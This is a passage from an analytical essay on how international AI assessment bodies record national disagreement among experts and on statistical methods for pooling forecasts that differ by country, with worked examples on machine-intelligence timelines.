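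In its discussion of elections, the Panel reports that some experts attribute recent incidents to interference that used AI and that others contest this. It does not say who these experts are, how many are on each side or where they come from. It also does not name the countries where the incidents happened, except in a footnote about Romania, whose constitutional court annulled an election.

National priorities affect an assessment earlier, when somebody decides which harms to include. The 2026 Safety Report covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and he calls fair access to computing power and data essential. The narrower scope left little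 room for these concerns in the chapters.

The UN Panel discusses at length the poor performance of AI in most of the world's languages and the position of countries that depend on foreign models. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, China's representative urged them to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

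Tucker and colleagues still think the Panel gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms of systems already in use. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. It could also reflect a considered judgment about which risks are most serious, but the Panel does not explain how it ranked its topics. The Japanese-German survey had a similar problem, because German experts had to judge a long list of fishing technologies that Japanese committees had chosen.

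### How sure the experts are

Climate assessments use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. In IPCC reports, for example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Authors who use the word therefore commit to a number, which makes disagreement harder to hide. Tucker and colleagues found no such vocabulary in the UN report and recommend that the Panel adopt one.

Readers of an international text may not look up how a fixed scale defines "likely", and the usual translation of the word may suggest a higher or lower probability in their own language. The German word *total* caused the same kind of problem in the Japanese-German survey, and back-translation would probably miss this one too. Printing the number beside the word each time would avoid most of the confusion.

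The scale also describes the group as a whole. A panel might call something "likely" whether its members all see a 70 per cent chance of it or are split between firm believers and firm doubters. Readers could not tell from the word whether the believers and doubters came from different countries.

### How experts can record dissent

Under the rules for the International AI Safety Report, the chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus in the advisory panel. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Britain wrote these rules for the first report. The UK government page that introduces them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the option to record dissent in July 2025, when work on the second report was under way.

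Only advisory panel members have this right. Since countries nominate them, a footnote could show that the Brazilian or Chinese nominee disagreed, which a reader can't learn from the UN text. But it might be unclear whether the objection was a government's position or the nominee's own, because some nominees are officials and others are researchers. In the 2025 edition, Canada's nominee was the government's chief science adviser and France's came from its national office for AI coordination, while Brazil's and Chile's were university researchers. China's was Yi Zeng, whose survey of Chinese views on strong AI appeared in the previous section.

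A general disclaimer in the Safety Report says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The UN Panel's members likewise affirm a "broad consensus", and nobody "is expected to endorse every single point". Such a disclaimer applies equally to a sentence that all 40 members accept and to one that ten of them reject, so it cannot show where they disagree.

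The UN General Assembly told the Panel to assess research but did not tell it how to settle disputes. Oweke reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. After the members were appointed, Britain's representative urged them to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. Tucker and colleagues found no such procedure in the preliminary report, although the Panel describes documenting scientific disagreements as part of its mandate. They recommend that the Panel publish how many members must agree before it claims a consensus, and how it treats minority views.

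The Panel's speed may partly explain the omission. Its members met for the first time in March 2026 and published in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, which will give it more time to describe disagreements.

### Governments that withheld support

The clearest national objections so far have come from governments, not experts. The General Assembly created the UN Panel without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

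The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She argued that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies, and she criticised how the UN had chosen the Panel's members. The Panel had not yet written anything, so the American vote was not a judgment on its findings.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, saying that he had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The objection shows that other countries may doubt a member's independence even if he formally serves in a personal capacity. The General Assembly requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report contains no declarations by individual members.

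The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, after supporting the previous edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. He did not say why, and the Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have objected to the content they saw in the drafts, or they may have been avoiding international agreements in general.

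Neither decision shows that American experts disagree with those elsewhere. About a third of the Safety Report's writers work for American institutions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that reviewed it. Judging national expert opinion by which governments signed would therefore have misrepresented many American experts. A government can also endorse a text that many of its scientists doubt.

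### Should governments approve the text?

During the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest link to it, by guiding its administration and having more influence on the choice of experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI.

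The argument for involving governments is that they are more likely to use findings they helped to shape. In Oweke's view, they trust institutions that respond to their priorities and understand their circumstances, and they may ignore scientists who work in complete isolation. A government that has approved a climate summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it later. Involvement also gives a voice to countries with few AI researchers, which would otherwise depend on one or two individual members to raise their concerns.

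The main argument against line-by-line government approval is that governments can press for softer wording of inconvenient findings, and readers may never learn that the published text was once stronger. Tucker and colleagues consider this the IPCC's most serious independence problem, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Government approval also takes time, although it is only part of the IPCC's six-to-seven-year cycle, which includes extensive reviews of drafts. AI changes too fast for such a cycle. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, growing roughly a thousandfold, so the evidence reviewed in the first year would be far out of date by publication.

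The experience of 2026 weakens both positions. No government approved the UN text, yet Tucker and colleagues complain that the experts who wrote it smoothed over their differences. Supporters of independence expect experts to state disagreements openly if governments stay out of the drafting, but forty people who want to publish a joint report have their own reasons to choose wording that everyone can accept. The United States commented on drafts of the Safety Report and then declined to sign it, although supporters of involvement expect it to bring acceptance. A right of approval might have kept US support in return for whatever changes the United States demanded. That right would not have answered the US complaint that the UN should not deal with AI governance at all.

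One possible compromise is for experts to write the reports and governments to approve them by a two-thirds majority. No single government could then block a finding, and outvoted governments could add a note of dissent instead of bargaining for vaguer wording. But two thirds of the governments could still vote to soften a sentence that the scientists considered correct.

Publishing the experts' drafts would at least expose such changes. While governments were still negotiating over the UN Panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended that each working group publish its report as a preliminary draft once the group had approved it. Readers could then compare the draft with the final version and see which findings had become weaker.

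## Ways to combine or report forecasts that differ by country

Averaging forecasts from different national panels makes sense only if the panels forecast the same event. Suppose one panel forecasts a technology for 2010 and another for 2020. If one date is for Japan and the other for Germany, the average, 2015, is wrong for both countries. Analysts therefore have to work out why the panels differ before they choose a formula for combining their forecasts.

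### Four parts of a gap

Two panels' forecasts can differ because of error, information, place, value or a combination of these. Errors are differences that a better survey would remove, such as those caused by a mistranslated topic or an unlucky draw of experts. Information is what one panel knows and the other does not. Place matters when each panel forecasts events in its own country, and value matters when the panels want different things. The table gives examples from the Japanese-German comparisons.

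| Part of the gap | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wording | "Flying boats", which German experts probably read as hydrofoils | Correct the question and ask again |
| Error from small panels | Surveying with gyroscopes, judged by five Germans and 65 Japanese | Average the dates, weighted by panel size, and state the margin of error |
| Information | Japanese experience of how hard handwriting recognition is | Exchange reasons, ask again, then combine |
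| Place | Ferry networks, expected in 2005 in Japan and 2019 in Germany | Keep both dates |
| Value | Nursing robots, which several German experts did not want | Publish each panel's ratings separately |

Averaging the ferry dates gives 2012. If both panels were right, Japan would have had its ferries for seven years by then, and Germany would not have any yet. For the gyroscopes, an average is reasonable if the two groups held the same views and their forecasts differed only by chance. The five Germans forecast 1995 and the Japanese 2001, so the weighted average is 2000.6.

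Many gaps between countries' forecasts have several parts. In the Finnish-Japanese survey, Finnish experts expected their country to be breaking down plant fibres with artificial proteins by 2039, and Japanese experts expected the same in Japan by 2032. The Finnish panel dated the first success anywhere in the world to 2032, and the Japanese panel to 2030. Two years of the seven-year gap therefore come from different expectations about the technology itself. The other five come from the expected delay between that first success and use at home, which was seven years for Finland and two for Japan. An analyst could combine the world dates but should keep the home dates separate.

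### Formulas for pooling

After correcting the errors and setting the home dates aside, analysts may still have two different probabilities for one event. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out which pooling formula is correct in which situation.

Averaging two probabilities is correct when they describe alternative cases and only one case applies. Suppose somebody asks whether a statement is true of Cambridge without saying whether they mean the English or the American city. If the probability is 30 per cent for one city and 80 per cent for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55 per cent. An analyst who thinks that one national panel is right but cannot tell which can average the panels' probabilities in the same way.

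The other formulas use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. If two experts start from an even chance and each finds separate evidence that justifies 4 to 1, multiplying their odds gives 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. Multiplying would suit two panels that had each run their own experiments.

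If both experts have seen the same evidence, multiplying their odds would count it twice. Analysts can instead average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives 4 to 1 again in the example. But two panels that reasoned perfectly from identical evidence would give identical forecasts. When their forecasts differ, at least one panel has misjudged the evidence or knows something the other doesn't, and a formula can't show which. This is also a problem when averaging forecasts from AI researchers in different regions, even though they read many of the same papers.

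Averaging odds can also produce probabilities that do not add up to 100 per cent. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent. Averaging the odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.5 per cent, while averaging the probabilities gives each event a third. Commenters replied that analysts can rescale the results to add up to 100, and that averaged odds have scored better on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

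Some forecasting teams also push the pooled probability towards 0 or 100 per cent, because they assume that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which this improved scores. However, in the geopolitical tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the best method for combining human forecasts pushed them less. There is little reason to make this adjustment for national panels that read the same literature, since they share much of their evidence.

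### A worked example

The 2016 median forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 30 years for researchers educated in Asia and 74 years for those educated in North America. These figures are ten years old, so they serve here to illustrate how the formulas differ, not as a current forecast.

A median does not give the probability for any other date, so suppose that HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives. Then

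probability within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where m is the group's median. For ten years this gives 21 per cent for the Asian group and 9 per cent for the North American one. The average probability is 15 per cent. The odds are 0.26 and 0.098, and the square root of their product is 0.16, which is a probability of 14 per cent.

Multiplying the odds without taking the root would give 2.5 per cent, far below both forecasts. That formula assumes that everyone started from a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within ten years and then found separate evidence against it. The respondents were not asked for their starting probabilities, but if they had started from 10 per cent, the corrected formula would give 19 per cent.

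The pooled median is the time by which the average probability reaches 50 per cent:

½ × (1 − 2^(−t/30)) + ½ × (1 − 2^(−t/74)) = ½.

Averaging the two groups' probabilities gives a pooled median of about 46 years, whereas averaging their medians would give 52. Averaging the odds also gives 46 years. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two probabilities, both averages equal 50 per cent when the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. At 46 years, the Asian group's probability is 65 per cent and the North American group's is 35. Choosing between averaging probabilities and averaging odds therefore doesn't affect the pooled date, but the weights can change it considerably.

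| How the two regions count | Weight on Asia | Chance within 10 years | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 15% | 46 years |
| By respondents in the 2016 survey | 55% | 15% | 44 years |
| By members of the 2025 Delphi panel on AI risks | 16% | 11% | 64 years |

The second row uses the shares of respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where 30.5 per cent were educated in Asia and 25.4 per cent in North America. The groups were nearly the same size, so weighting them by size changes little. The third row applies the regional mix of the AI-risk panel, with 17 members in Asia and 91 in North America, to the same forecasts. This change in weights alone moves the date by 18 years.

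Weighting regions by their number of experts is right if the experts are interchangeable across regions and differ only by chance. Otherwise it gives more influence to whichever region received more invitations or answered more of them. Weighting regions equally makes the result depend on how analysts define a region. If they counted every European country separately and North America as one region, Europe would dominate the result.

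Assuming a constant yearly chance also affects the figures. It gives an average probability of 13 per cent within nine years, while the survey's own curves, which cover all respondents, give 10 per cent. The true curves probably rose more slowly at first than this assumption implies.

### Weighting by past accuracy

Headcounts and equal weights both ignore skill. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their measured skill. Analysts ask each expert test questions from the expert's own field, to which the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The analysts score how closely those percentages match how often the truth falls below each value, and how narrow the ranges are. They multiply the two scores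 to get the expert's weight on the actual forecast questions. Experts with poor scores may get no weight.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tests weighting experts by their performance on test questions, using 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 such questions. It sets the weights with about 80 per cent of each study's questions and checks them on the rest. Forecasts combined with these weights scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

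They also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and comparing the shuffled panels with the real one. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill did not persist from question to question.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from combining the experts' whole probability curves rather than from weighting the experts. Cooke and colleagues found that the common practice of averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted combinations. They call this a 65 per cent improvement, but the weighted combinations' errors were 39 per cent smaller. Combining the curves with equal weights already made the errors 32 per cent smaller. The weights removed only about an eighth of the remaining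 error, and the comparison seems to include the questions used to set the weights, which would exaggerate their benefit.

Averaging medians does so badly because a few very high guesses can pull up the result. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined curves were close to 200.

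Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that all of them consider almost impossible. If one expert is nearly sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. The same would happen with two national panels whose ranges are narrow and far apart.

The evidence for weighting is weaker in forecasts of COVID-19. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used a year of weekly forecasts for five European countries to compare a combination of all available models with combinations of the 3, 5, 8 or 10 that had done best over the previous four weeks. Selecting the best models brought no clear gain, whether or not they were also weighted by their scores. Adding models helped more, especially going from two to four. The result does not refute Cooke's method for experts, because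 these were computer models with a short record. But the models, like national panels, were forecasting events that had not yet happened, whereas Cooke's test questions often have answers that already exist.

Ten test questions may also be too few to tell good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. It also cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as other schemes.

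Weighting experts by past accuracy is harder for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because experts who forecast near-term milestones well may not forecast HLMI well. Organisers should assign any accuracy weights to individual experts rather than to countries, since experts within a country differ far more than national medians do.

#### Taking the median of many forecasts

A median needs no weights and limits the influence of extreme forecasts. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (2023), Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues combined forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries. They began with the mean but switched to the median after four months because a few anomalous forecasts had made the combined range extremely wide. The median did better than the mean whichever weights they tried. *Measuring Judgment Quality in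 Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found the same general pattern among people in forecasting tournaments.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts make so many extreme errors that the average forecast may never stabilize as more experts are added.

The median doesn't help with only two panels, because the median of two numbers is their average. With many panels, it can hide a well-founded outlying forecast as easily as a mistaken one. If only one panel out of nine knows that a project has failed, its later forecast date barely moves the median.

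### When to leave forecasts apart

Forecasts don't need to be pooled if they all lead to the same decision. Suppose a ministry would start preparing for HLMI if the chance within ten years were above 5 per cent. Both groups' forecasts in the 2016 example are above that level, so the ministry can act without deciding which is right. If the threshold were 12 per cent, the ministry would prepare if it used the Asian forecast and wait if it used the North American one. It would also prepare if it used either pooled figure, 14 or 15 per cent, but it should know that its decision depends on which group it believes.

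*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that analysts may do better to test how each view changes the outcome than to merge them. This approach suits national panels whose disagreements nobody can yet explain.

### Forecasts of harm

When panels rate a harm, they can disagree about how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether people should accept the risk. Only the probability has a true answer that researchers can later check. They cannot confirm a 10 per cent forecast from one event, but about a tenth of the many events given that forecast should happen. Analysts can pool these probabilities.

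Severity ratings combine facts with value judgments. Organisers can include countable harms in the definition of the event, as the Delphi panel on AI risks did with its threshold of deaths or losses. The remaining judgments are comparisons with no factual answer, such as whether a year of blackouts is worse than a rigged election. Acceptability depends on who gains from a technology and who bears the risk, and experts have no special authority over it. Organisers should publish each panel's ratings of severity and acceptability and let governments and the public weigh them.

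Multiplying probability by severity can hide disagreement between panels. If one panel gives a harm a probability of 40 per cent and a severity of 10 out of 100, and another gives it a probability of 10 per cent and a severity of 40, both products are 4. A risk register that lists only the product would make the panels appear to agree, although the first considers the harm more likely and less severe than the second does.

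The pooling formula also matters much more for rare harms than in the HLMI example. If one panel sees a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and another sees 0.1 per cent, averaging the probabilities gives about 5 per cent, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 per cent. Readers shown only one of these figures would not know that the choice of formula had changed it about fivefold.

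### A practical procedure

The following steps would remove many of the avoidable gaps and make the rest easier to interpret.

1. Experts from all the countries write the questions together, and each country proposes an equal share. Every question states the event, the place and the evidence that would settle it. The answer sheet has a box for "never" and no early final year.
2. Organisers use team translation, with back-translation as an extra check, and test the questions in interviews with a few experts in each country.
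3. Organisers match the panels by field, type of employer and seniority, and record where each expert studied and works.
4. Every expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for the first success anywhere in the world, and separate ones for general use in a named country.
5. After the first round, the panels see each other's answers and reasons. Organisers keep the answers from both rounds, because pressure to agree can close a gap without anybody learning anything.
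6. Organisers publish each panel's results beside any pooled figure, along with the panel sizes, the weights and their best explanation of the remaining gaps. "Unknown" is an acceptable explanation.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports practitioners' advice to include at least six experts, and their feeling that the benefit of adding more begins to drop after twelve. A panel of that size may be enough to collect the main arguments, but it is too small to compare countries. If answers have a spread of nine years, as in the German survey, the medians of two twelve-member panels would typically differ by 3.4 years by chance alone. Reducing this difference to one year would take about 140 people in each panel.

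Publishing the gaps between countries would also show experts how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10 per cent answered "a lot", while 44 per cent answered "not much", although forecasts in the field vary by decades.

### Objections

According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, formal elicitation is the most rigorous approach but takes significant time and resources. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to research. Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the statistics. They also discourage mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts,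 the method used in the Japanese and German surveys.

Organisers can limit the cost by using the full procedure for only a few questions. A short survey can find the largest gaps between panels, and interviews can then examine the gaps that would change a decision. In the environmental-health procedure, the more elaborate process is only for cases where the answer is critical to policy or values differ widely, and a smaller one is suggested where new information will arrive soon. AI forecasts often fit both descriptions, which is a reason to ask the panels a few questions often instead of running one large survey every five years.

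Publishing results by country could also turn experts into national representatives. A government might press its panel for a flattering date, or quote the panel as proof that the country is ahead. The bodies that assess AI for governments mostly avoid this problem by not publishing results by country. Anonymous answers and a minimum panel size would help protect individuals, and organisers could choose the experts themselves instead of asking governments to nominate them. These measures would not fully protect experts who fear their own government. Where that fear is serious, organisers should warn readers that answers may be guarded, or report several countries together as a region.

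Separate reporting can also lead readers to give equal credit to unequal forecasts, as may happen if a newspaper prints one from five people who know little about a subject beside one from 150 specialists. Publishing the size and knowledge of each panel, and dropping results that rest on a handful of answers, would address this problem. Several of the widest gaps between Japanese and German forecasts rested on that few answers. Even when countries' forecasts are reported separately, a panel with a good record on test questions deserves more weight in a pooled probability, whatever its nationality. That record does not give it more say over which risks other countries should accept.
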